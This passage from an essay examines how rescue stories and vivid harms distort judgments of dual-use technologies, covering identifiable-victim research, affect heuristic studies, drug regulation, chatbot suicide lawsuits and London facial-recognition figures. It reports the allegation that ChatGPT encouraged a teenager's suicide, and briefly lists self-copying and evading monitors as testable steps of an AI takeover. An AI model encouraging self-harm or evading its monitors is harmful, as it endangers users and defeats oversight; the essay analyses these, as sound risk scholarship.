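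The researchers then tried to remove the difference by first teaching some participants that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. This lesson cut giving to the girl to $1.36 and left giving to the statistical victims almost unchanged at $1.26. In another experiment, printing the statistics alongside the girl's story reduced donations from $2.38 to $1.43. People also gave the girl less after calculating how far objects would travel ($1.19) than after describing their feelings about words such as "baby" ($2.34). Neither task changed giving to statistical victims.

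If these results are right, a council could weaken the influence of a rescue story by printing the system's full record beside it. But participants in these experiments became more consistent because they cared less about the girl, and their concern for the millions did not increase. Council members who read the figures might likewise be less impressed by a rescue but no more concerned about wrongful stops.

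The two letters differed in more than the number of victims. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that the letter about the girl had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help her. The other letter listed facts without a picture, and the people in it included adults. Any of these differences could have affected donations.

Kogut and Ritov (2005) compared one victim with a group of eight in *The "identified victim" effect* and found that identifying the victims increased contributions mainly when there was only one. This suggests that a story about one abducted baby would move people more than a story about a busload of children, even though rescuing the busload saves more lives. Butts and colleagues (2019) combined results from 13,259 people in *Helping one or helping many?* and also found that people tended to help less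 as the group of victims grew.

### From $1.66 to less than a cent

Later evidence has been much less favourable. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect relationship.

In Small and colleagues' first experiment, the amounts people gave had a standard deviation of about $2, meaning they typically differed from the average by roughly that much. With that much variation and two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 20 cents in the average donation. Small and colleagues had found a difference of $1.66.

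Even 20 cents may be too high. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so averages of published results tend to exaggerate the effect. Maier and colleagues reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data to correct for this and estimated a correlation of about 0.002, which amounts to less than one cent on the same assumptions. One study in the data, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of only 0.004.

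Attempts to repeat the famous experiments have also failed. Maier and colleagues repeated Small and colleagues' work and found no support for the effect. Theirs is the one attempt listed in FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In 2019, other researchers repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, about 15 times as many people as in the original. Neither identifying the sick children nor changing the number of children affected how much people would give.

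Both replications asked people what they would give if they had the money, so a generous answer cost them nothing, whereas Small and colleagues let people keep or donate real dollars. In the 2019 replication, people could offer at most $5 and offered about $3 on average. Many chose the maximum, which could have hidden some of the difference between the groups. So these replications do not rule out an effect on real donations.

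Other tests did use real money. Hart and colleagues cite an experiment by Lesner and Rasmussen in which a charity's letters raised no more when they described one identifiable victim than when they gave statistics. In July 2026 a team led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam reviewed which findings about charitable giving survive when other researchers test them. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that the identifiable-victim effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The original experiments also used real money, but they were small. Small and colleagues' first one had 121 participants in four groups, about 30 in each.

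It is therefore very unlikely that people generally give much more to identified victims, but a narrower effect could still exist. In *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal for money shows a photograph of a child who is poor and not to blame. An abducted baby is not to blame either, but a police chief describing her rescue isn't asking for a donation to her. The evidence for the narrower effect also comes from the published studies whose average effect Maier and colleagues found to be inflated, so it needs to be tested in new experiments.

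Participants in the 2019 replication showed no special concern for a single dying child, but they also didn't respond to numbers as they should. They offered about as much for one child as for eight.

### Support for policies

A council that votes on cameras is choosing a policy, and the early evidence on policies pointed the opposite way from the evidence on donations. Hart and colleagues describe research by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that Americans supported welfare programmes less after a news story about one poor person than after statistics about poverty. In an earlier study, Hart found that people supported climate policies more after reading about the danger to many polar bears than to one.

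Hart and colleagues suspected that the results might differ because some researchers had measured donations and others support for policies, so they measured both. In their first experiment, 924 Americans saw an appeal from an invented charity for poor single mothers. It featured one woman, five women, millions of women, or one woman with the statistics. Participants said how much they would donate from a possible $50 prize and whether they supported bills to pay for emergency aid and job training. In the second experiment, 1,085 people read about either one starving girl or girls across Kenya, in otherwise nearly identical words. The number of victims had no significant effect on donations or policy support in either experiment.

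These experiments were large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed one as small as Lee and Feeley's average effect. Still, their results make it unlikely that a single case regularly shifts support for a policy by a large amount.

Rescue stories might still win more support than Iyengar's stories about poverty did, because hardly anyone would blame a six-week-old baby for her own abduction. Some readers do blame a poor person for being poor, which may be why a single case reduced support for welfare.

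But people could still hope to save Jessica while she was in the well, whereas the baby in Missouri is already safe, and no vote can help her. If the council renews its contract, the people who benefit will be next year's victims, who are no more identifiable than the people the cameras will harm. Hart and colleagues cite research showing that an identified victim attracts more help when the help goes to that victim than when it goes to her group. This suggests that a past rescue should influence people less than an appeal for someone still in danger.

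Very few of these experiments ask people to accept harm to others in exchange for a rescue. An earthquake scenario in Jenni and Loewenstein's second study does. A man or woman is trapped in a collapsed car park, and traffic on a nearby motorway might shake the rubble. Closing the motorway would slightly reduce the danger but would divert 230,000 cars a day and add an hour and a half to the average journey into the city. If each car carried one person on one trip, the delays would total about 39 years every day.

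Some participants learned only the victim's sex. Others also learned the victim's age, job and family circumstances, and some saw a picture as well. These details had no consistent effect on support for closing the motorway. People who saw the picture said they cared slightly less about the victim, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Every version had one particular person under the rubble, so the experiment didn't test how people would have weighed the delays against a purely statistical death.

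In another of their scenarios, participants imagined running a hospital on a tight budget. Some refused an expensive treatment that had a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. Others refused to pay for lead tests for every child in the area, where there was a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal dose. In both cases a child then died. Participants who had refused the treatment felt significantly more responsible for the death than those who had refused the tests, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

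That result may be closer to a council's situation than the donation experiments are. A council member who votes against the cameras may imagine facing the parents of a child the cameras could have found, while few people imagine facing a motorist the police stopped by mistake. But the participants were describing how they would feel after a decision the researchers had already made for them. A council member who expects to feel guilty might change their vote, or might vote the same way anyway.

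There is also some evidence from professionals. In 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that doctors considering hypothetical cases were more willing to order an extra test for an individual patient than to recommend it for a group of similar patients. The individual was not a real, named person, so merely thinking about one patient at a time seems to have changed what the doctors thought worth doing. A rescue story can lead a council to think in the same way.

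### One option at a time, or two side by side

People often judge an option differently when they can compare it with another. In a 1996 experiment, one group was willing to pay more for a dictionary in perfect condition than another group would pay for one with twice as many entries and a torn cover. People who saw both preferred the larger one. A torn cover looks bad even without a comparison, but most people don't know how many entries a dictionary should have until they see another one.

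Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, applied this idea to medical aid. His two experiments, one about children with cancer and one about adults with Covid-19, drew almost 2,000 usable responses in total. Some people judged a single project (separate evaluation), others rated two projects side by side and divided money between them (joint evaluation), and a third group had to choose one project (forced choice).

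When two projects would each save three patients, people mildly preferred to save identified patients. When forced to choose, 73% chose the identified children and 65% chose the identified adults. Most people seem willing to use a name or a face as a tie-breaker.

The more important test set one identified patient against three unidentified patients:

| How people judged the projects | Children with cancer: one identified / three unidentified | Adults with Covid-19: one identified / three unidentified |
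|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 100, seen separately | 80 / 80 | 56 / 60 |
| Rating out of 100, seen together | 63 / 87 | 49 / 77 |
| Share of the money, seen together | 31% / 69% | 28% / 72% |
| Forced choice | 13% / 87% | 13% / 87% |

People who saw only one project rated the one identified child as highly as the three unidentified children. Once they could compare the two projects, they overwhelmingly preferred to save the three.

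In Erlandsson's other ratings, when people evaluated each project separately, identifying three patients raised a project's rating by about eight points for children and ten for adults. Saving three identified patients instead of one raised it by seven points for children and 14 for adults. This suggests that identifying the patients improved the rating by roughly as much as saving two more of them. But it did not significantly increase the share of a budget that people would give to a project they saw alone, and that share is probably a better guide to spending decisions than the rating.

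The share of the group saved again had a much larger effect. One group rated a project that saved four out of four patients at 73, and another rated a project that saved six out of 100 at 44. Comparing the projects reduced this distortion but did not remove it. When people had to choose between the two, 46% still picked the one that saved fewer lives, as did 38% in a second experiment where that project saved four out of five patients.

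These choices were hypothetical, and the numbers were small enough to compare at a glance. A council's decision is also usually closer to separate evaluation, because its members hear about a rescue and then vote yes or no on a contract. They could instead compare two complete options. For the invented camera tool, for example, one option could be no restrictions, with ten rescues and 2,000 harms, and the other a warrant rule, with nine rescues and 500 harms. If Erlandsson's results carry over, members should then find the difference of 1,500 harms much harder to ignore.

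### Could one story change the council member's vote?

In the original figures for the invented tool, the benefits exceed the harms only if one rescue matters more than 200 wrongful stops or exposures. The council member described earlier thinks, on reflection, that a rescue matters as much as 100. A story about one child would lead her to support the tool only if it more than doubled the weight she gives to a rescue.

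Suppose a story increases this weight by the same proportion as identification increased donations. For the two averages, the increase below is calculated assuming that people give $1.17 to statistical victims and that donations vary as much as they did in Small and colleagues' experiment.

| Evidence | Increase in giving | Weight of a rescue, starting from 100 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, first experiment | 142% | 242 |
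| Small and Loewenstein, housing charity | 26% | 126 |
| Lee and Feeley, average | 17% | 117 |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected average | Less than 1% | 101 |

Only the largest of the original results would change her vote. An increase of 17% could sway a colleague who already thought a rescue was worth 180 harms, since it would raise his figure to about 211. The corrected average would change almost nobody's vote. This comparison is rough because donations are an imperfect guide to how council members weigh harms, but it suggests that the identifiable-victim effect can explain very little of any general tendency to overvalue rescues.

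Ignoring numbers could explain more of the distortion than identifying the victim does. If people offer the same amount for one child as for eight, a council member might compare one rescue with one wrongful stop instead of ten rescues with 2,000 wrongful stops. She would then favor the rescue almost every time, whether or not she knew the child's name. Showing her both totals together should help, although Erlandsson's participants only had to see that three patients are more than one. She also has to decide how many wrongful stops a rescue is worth, and she can't work that out from the totals.

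## How vivid benefits and vivid harms change perceived risk

The identifiable-victim effect would change how much a council member cares about a rescue, but the story could also change how dangerous she thinks the system is. After hearing how plate readers helped police find a child, she may decide that the cameras are safe as well as useful, even though she has heard nothing about wrongful stops.

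The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling (affect) about a thing. The story gives the council member a good feeling about the cameras. To judge how risky they are, she would need to know how often officers stop the wrong car and how many people search the database without a good reason. She doesn't know, so when someone asks her, she relies on that feeling and answers that the risk is low.

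This inference is especially bad for a dual-use system, because a tool that gets better at finding kidnappers probably also gets better at helping stalkers find their former girlfriends.

The mistake could change a vote. In the invented camera system, ten rescues come with 2,000 wrongful stops or exposures. A council member who thinks a rescue matters as much as 100 of these harms should vote against the tool. But she would support it if her good feeling led her to guess fewer than 1,000 harms. Printing the true number would prevent this, but cities seldom have it.

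### Why people think useful things are safe

Risk and benefit are probably positively correlated in the real world. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) points out that societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous ones that remain are mostly useful. Yet people tend to rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as the reverse.

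*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found, using two different measures, that people tend to see an activity as less risky when they see it as more beneficial. The study also linked this pattern to each person's overall opinion of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low.

That link doesn't prove that feelings cause the judgments. People may like vaccines because they have correctly concluded that vaccines are useful and safe. Or people who are asked about the risk of X-rays may subtract the benefits before answering.

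Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people should rely more on a mental shortcut when they are in a hurry. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean that the students who saw the most benefit always saw the least risk. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 for the hurried students and 0.07 for the others.

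A second analysis of the same ratings gave a weaker result. When the researchers calculated one correlation for each student across the items, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Reading only about benefits

The second experiment more closely resembles hearing a rescue story. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student's texts made only one kind of claim: high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The text on the benefits of nuclear power, for example, said that it needs no imported oil and can meet growing demand, but did not mention accidents or waste.

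The ratings mostly moved as the affect heuristic predicts. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text mentioned no benefits.

Individual students were much less predictable. Only half of the texts changed the rating they were meant to change, and in 45% of those cases the other rating moved as predicted. Both changes therefore occurred in about 23% of attempts. A technology's average rating can shift even though most readers do not respond this way.

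Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same texts and better statistical methods (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022).

| What people read about the technology | What they then rated | Average change (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Its benefits are high | Its risk | −0.62 |
| Its benefits are low | Its risk | −0.14 |
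| Its risks are high | Its benefit | −1.01 |
| Its risks are low | Its benefit | +0.74 |

In the first row, which is the relevant one for rescue stories, people who read only about benefits thought the technology was somewhat less risky than before. This effect held up in a large replication, unlike the identifiable-victim effect, but the change was modest, at six-tenths of a point. The second row contradicts the theory, since learning that a technology is not very useful should have made it seem more dangerous.

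Reading about risks lowered perceived benefit (third row) by more than reading about benefits lowered perceived risk. If that holds outside the laboratory, a frightening story about a camera network would lower people's estimate of its benefits more than a heartwarming story would lower their estimate of its risks.

Neither experiment showed that feelings caused the effect. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, which would move the two answers in opposite directions without any emotion. This hardly matters for a council, because the error in the estimated risk is the same. A more important limitation is that the experiments used general descriptions of technologies. A story about one rescued child might have a stronger or weaker effect than a paragraph about oil imports.

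### What people believe about AI

Recent research offers mixed support for the idea that people have one overall feeling about AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, cites a survey in which people considered the use of AI to decide legal cases very risky and of limited benefit. That fits the affect heuristic, but people could also have reached both conclusions by thinking carefully about courts.

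*LLMs for health* (2026), a survey about health chatbots, fits less well. People who had used chatbots saw more benefits than those who had only heard of them, and people who trusted institutions also saw more benefits. Perceived risk was instead linked with more education and left-wing politics. If one feeling had determined both answers, the groups that saw the most benefit should also have seen the least risk.

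In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people's views of AI shifted within a single session after they read about its risks, but describing AI in human-like language made almost no difference. Similarly, Jenni and Loewenstein found that vivid details about a victim hardly affected how important a rescue seemed. The content of a story about a technology may matter more than how vividly it is told.

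*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift. After a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unrestrained AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. AI experts who read articles about safety also became only slightly more concerned, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) could not establish that the articles had any effect. Most council members know little about camera databases, so they probably resemble the newcomers at Harvard more than the experts.

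These three studies gave people information about risks. A closer test of a rescue story's effect would be to tell people about an AI system saving someone, then ask them how often they think the system harms people.

### When statistics win

A council may hear figures as well as a story. Experiments that compare the two do not generally show that the story has more influence, though many people assume it will.

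In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues combined earlier experiments on persuasion and found that statistics influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. A council member could therefore accept every figure in a report on license plate readers and still intend to vote the way a story favors.

Traci Freling and colleagues combined 61 studies in 2020 and found that stories were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally involved, as when the subject was a severe threat, their own health or something else that affected them directly. Statistics were more persuasive when people were less involved. People also paid more attention to statistics when choosing for somebody else than for themselves.

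These results suggest opposing influences on a vote on cameras. An abducted baby is in severe danger, which makes the story more persuasive, but council members are choosing for a city, which gives the figures more weight. Experience might also help, since members vote on many contracts and hear many sad stories.

The experiments also gave statistics an advantage they often lack in practice, because each experiment supplied figures for people to read. In a council meeting, the police chief has a story about a rescue, but usually nobody has a count of wrongful stops, so the council has no figures to weigh against the story.

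### Ten rescues or one in 100,000

Even when people have figures for a risk, they can react to how bad or good an outcome would be while largely ignoring how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* distinguishes "risk as feelings", a fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. Risk as feelings could fail to reflect probability because a parent who imagines a kidnapping, for example, pictures much the same scene whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

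In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid various chances of an unpleasant outcome. To avoid losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical person would pay $7 if the chance was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. The shock was 99 times more likely in the second case, but people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid it.

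The evidence for pleasant outcomes is weaker. In the same paper, most people preferred a 1% chance of kissing their favourite film star to a 1% chance of $50, but preferred the money when both were certain. Dozens of laboratories later jointly repeated this experiment and did not find the effect. So it is unclear how much people ignore the odds of a good outcome such as a rescue.

Neglecting the denominator is a related mistake. In experiments by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein in 1994, people could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. Many chose a bowl with seven red beans among 100 over a bowl with one red bean among ten. Some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

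Professionals make the same mistake. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether to discharge a patient from a psychiatric hospital. When an expert reported that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When the expert described the same risk as a 20% chance, only 21% refused. The first wording may have led clinicians to picture 20 violent people.

Denominator neglect can help or hurt a rescue story. A police chief can make the invented camera tool sound more useful by saying that it rescues ten people a year instead of one per 100,000 searches. A critic can likewise make it sound more harmful by saying that it harms 2,000 people a year instead of one per 500 searches. Both counts are accurate, and a council member who hears them but ignores the million searches will probably be more struck by the larger number. The comparison becomes misleading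 when one side gives a count and the other gives a percentage.

### When a story makes torture seem to work

The ticking-bomb story asks readers to assume that torture works. A few researchers have tested whether such stories also make people believe it.

In 2014 Shannon Houck, Lucian Conway and Meredith Repke asked people to imagine torture that might save someone's life. People were more inclined to think torture works when the person in danger was someone close to them than when it was a stranger. The victim's identity doesn't affect whether a captive will tell the truth, so the participants' wish to save the person seems to have influenced a factual belief.

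Such beliefs matter because people rely on them to decide whether torture is acceptable. *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action* (Houck, McFarland and colleagues, 2019) reports six studies in which people explained their opinions about torture more by whether it works than by whether it is wrong in itself. Believing that torture works strongly predicted support for it, even after the researchers controlled for other known differences between people. They found a similar pattern for other interrogation techniques. Some of the influence could run the other way, since people who already support torture have a reason to believe it works. But together with the 2014 experiment, these studies suggest that caring about a victim can lead people to think torture works, and that this belief can lead them to support it.

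In *If Torture is Wrong, What About 24?*, Kearns and Young (2017) tested whether fiction can start the same process. The television series *24* followed an American agent who often tortured terrorists and usually got the truth within minutes. Kearns and Young randomly assigned 150 people to watch a dramatised interrogation in which torture worked, one in which it failed, or one without torture. People who saw torture work became more supportive of it.

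People who saw torture fail did not become less supportive of it. Kearns and Young connect this result with the Senate's critical report on the CIA's interrogations. If seeing a failure doesn't reduce support, an audit may not undo the effect of earlier success stories. The comparison is imperfect because one fictional failure is poor evidence that torture fails, so viewers were sensible to ignore it. Those who saw torture succeed were wrong to learn from that fiction.

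The experiment was also small, with about 50 people in each group. Kearns and another political scientist, Casey Delehanty, returned to the question in 2021 and found no evidence that watching torture in films changed people's opinions. A dramatised success may have a brief effect or none. There is considerably stronger evidence that people's factual beliefs about torture are correlated with their support for it.

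### Deaths from drugs and deaths from waiting

All of these effects could also work in reverse. A vivid harm might make a technology seem useless as well as dangerous, and draw attention away from benefits spread thinly over many people.

Economists have long accused drug regulators of giving too much weight to visible harms. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, and their families may testify before Congress. If it spends an extra year checking a drug that would have saved 10,000 lives in that time, those people die of the disease they already had, and their families will probably never know that a treatment was waiting for approval. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug,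 although hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

Thalidomide, the best-known drug disaster, shows how a vivid harm can lead to a general rule. Many women took the sedative for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around 1960, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress responded to the scandal by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective. But the problem with thalidomide was its safety, and American law already required evidence of that, which was why Kelsey could hold it up. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the new requirement had greatly reduced the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them.

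Requiring proof of effectiveness may still be a good rule, because patients who take a useless drug waste money and may go without a better one. Those harms are also diffuse. But the rule needed a different argument from the one based on thalidomide.

Deaths from approved drugs can also be hard to see. The painkiller Vioxx was sold in the United States from 1999 to 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that it caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. Heart attacks are so common that no doctor could tell from one patient that the drug was to blame, and researchers found the danger by comparing large groups. An agency that tried only to avoid headlines could therefore be too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others.

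Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat reached a similar conclusion by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. American regulators traditionally design trials so that a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that a chance of roughly 25% would be better. For some milder conditions, they found the usual standard too permissive. Regulators therefore seem to give too much weight to visible deaths when judging drugs for the deadliest diseases, but this does not justify approving every drug faster.

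### Deaths linked to chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility. Other families have brought similar cases against OpenAI and another chatbot company, Character.AI.

Two months later, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that meant about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate counts people in distress but doesn't measure how the chatbot affected them. It therefore can't show that the danger is enormous, as a critic might claim, or that chatbots hardly ever cause a death, as a defender might argue by comparing the figure with the handful of lawsuits.

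A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers its users' overall risk of suicide. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die this way every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered that risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year.

In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Their reports have the same weakness as those of grateful patients in breast-cancer screening, because some of the students would have recovered anyway. Lawsuits, in turn, leave out the people a chatbot helps. To find out whether chatbots do more good than harm, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access to them.

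The lawsuits are about whether a company was at fault in a particular death. A carmaker cannot excuse faulty brakes by showing that cars also save lives when they take patients to hospital. Individual cases can also reveal a fault that does not show up in averages. On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in very long conversations. A company can fix that without withdrawing the chatbot. The story becomes misleading when someone uses it as an estimate of how often chatbots kill, or as a reason to ban them.

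### Catastrophes that have never happened

Some arguments about AI begin with a harm that nobody has seen. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. It called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months.

An imagined catastrophe can also support the case for a dual-use system. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from common materials, so that almost any angry person could destroy a city. He suggests that a government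 might have to watch everyone all the time to prevent this. He describes people wearing tags round their necks with cameras and microphones, and AI checking the recordings for signs of bomb-making.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend the tags now, and he discusses the danger that such a system would help a tyrant. But a less careful reader could use his example as a rescue story in which the tags save everybody. That story would have the same gaps as the ticking bomb, because it assumes that the tags would catch the bomb-maker, that nothing less intrusive would work, and that officials would watch only for bombs.

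Other people use imagined catastrophes to argue for faster deployment. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies and some safety organisations have used a supposed arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail traditional safety tests. Khlaaf and West want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, as they say American institutions did for nuclear power. An imagined catastrophe can therefore be used to support restricting AI, using it to watch everyone, or giving it to the army sooner, but imagining the catastrophe does not show which of these would prevent it.

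But a risk should not be dismissed just because it is speculative. Suppose a technology has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. It would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year, far more than most things governments regulate cause. Yet there would be a 99.9% chance of no such disaster in its first ten years. Even if the chance were 10% a year, ten years would pass without a disaster about 35% of the time. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence against the risk of a rare catastrophe, just as one rescue is very weak evidence for a system that police use a million times a year.

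The case for caution is stronger when a loss can't be reversed. A city that regrets buying cameras can cancel the contract, and it will have learned something from the wrongful stops, but nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. A very large and permanent possible loss can therefore deserve weight before it has happened.

A weakness of this argument is that it depends on the assumed chance of disaster. If the chance is one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, the average falls from 100,000 deaths a year to one. Without evidence about the chance, anyone can justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster, much as Luban's interrogators could justify more torture by guessing a higher chance of success.

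### Telling a sound scenario from a misleading one

When engineers first assessed nuclear reactors, they had no record of major accidents to count. They broke an imagined accident into steps, such as a burst pipe followed by a failed pump, and estimated the likelihood of each step partly from equipment failures elsewhere. The results were uncertain, but other engineers could check them and dispute the estimate for a particular pump. A scenario for an AI catastrophe is more useful when its author also breaks it into steps. Critics can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, evade its monitors and obtain money, but they can't test a scenario that consists only of "an AI system takes over."

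Analysts can then compare an estimate with a standard set beforehand. Khlaaf and West describe one from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. In a world of eight billion people, the imagined technology that causes an average of 100,000 deaths a year would kill 12.5 per million, which is below Starr's limit but 125 times his target. An average also treats a billion deaths in one disaster the same as a billion spread over ten thousand years, so risk analysts assess the chance of mass-casualty events separately.

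How much a proposed measure would reduce the chance of a disaster matters more to a decision than the size of the disaster. Suppose universal surveillance would halve a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that killed a billion people, which would save 50,000 lives a year on average. If it also created a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a dictatorship that killed a billion people, it would cause 100,000 deaths a year on average and do more harm than good. Someone who describes only one of these disasters leaves out half of the comparison.

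The measure also has to fit the scenario. The missile attack in the Pentagon's argument supported an exception for missile defence, not "all lawful uses" of Claude. Thalidomide supported strict safety tests. A chatbot that fails in long conversations is a reason to fix or limit long conversations. Each vivid example was a good argument for a narrower measure than some people wanted.

Stories of rescue and stories of harm should be held to the same standard. A council member who dismisses a stalking case as an anecdote should not accept a rescue as proof, and one who asks how many searches it took to produce a single rescue should ask the same about the stalking case. The exception is a harm that cannot be undone, which deserves attention before a trial begins even if it has never happened in that city. For example, a city can stop using a camera network after a six-month trial, but if somebody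 steals the records of where every driver has been, the city cannot get them back.

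## Rescue stories about AI systems beside their full records

No real system has figures as complete as those for the invented camera tool, but four have enough of a record to compare with their best-known successes: live facial recognition in London, a search for missing children in Delhi, software that scans American pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm, and AI models that find security flaws.

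### London: a sex offender and a six-year-old girl

On 10 January 2025, cameras on a police van in south-east London identified David Cheneler, a 73-year-old registered sex offender, walking with a six-year-old girl. A court had jailed him in 2019 for 21 child abuse offences, and an order banned him from being alone with any child under 14. According to the BBC's *Sex offender spotted with child by face ID cameras*, he had collected the girl from school as a favour to her mother, who knew nothing about his past. He went back to prison for two years for breaching the order and carrying a lock-knife.

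The police said nobody had made allegations against Cheneler on this occasion, and a detective said only that it was "possible" he would have gone on to abuse the girl. The cameras exposed a breach of a court order and may have saved a child. The officers who supervise registered offenders might eventually have discovered the breach. But Cheneler had already spent a year getting to know the family and had collected the girl twice, so they probably would not have caught him that day without the cameras.

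The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has told the story for more than one purpose. It appears in Police Professional's *Arrest landmark for MPS officers using live facial recognition*, which marked 1,035 arrests. The force's June 2026 release, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, used it as one of three case studies while announcing fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year. That version omits the detective's caution. Another of the three case studies has conflicting dates. It says a man stopped in March 2025 had been wanted "for over a year" for a burglary in January 2025.

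### 4.65 million faces

The software converts each passing face into a set of numbers and compares them with those for the faces on a watchlist, which in 2026 usually held 17,000 to 18,500 people. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to speak to the person. With a higher threshold, the system produces fewer false alerts but misses more people the police are looking for.

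The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists figures for each deployment. The 2026 totals below are rough sums of those figures up to 16 October. For the year to September 2025, the numbers of deployments and alerts come from Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, and the other figures come from the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

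| | September 2024 to September 2025 | January to mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,880 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,500 |

In 2026, about one face in 270,000 caused a confirmed false alert. The force often quotes this error rate per face, but it would be low even for a mediocre system, because hardly any passers-by resemble someone on the list. The share of alerts that are false is a stricter measure, and it was also low, at about one in 170. The police classed about 50 other alerts as true but unconfirmed, and even if all of those were wrong, only about 2% of alerts would have been false.

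South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Critics who still cite the early trials are describing a much worse system than the one London has now.

The false alerts in the year to September 2025 also did little recorded harm. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Officers arrested nobody because of a false alert.

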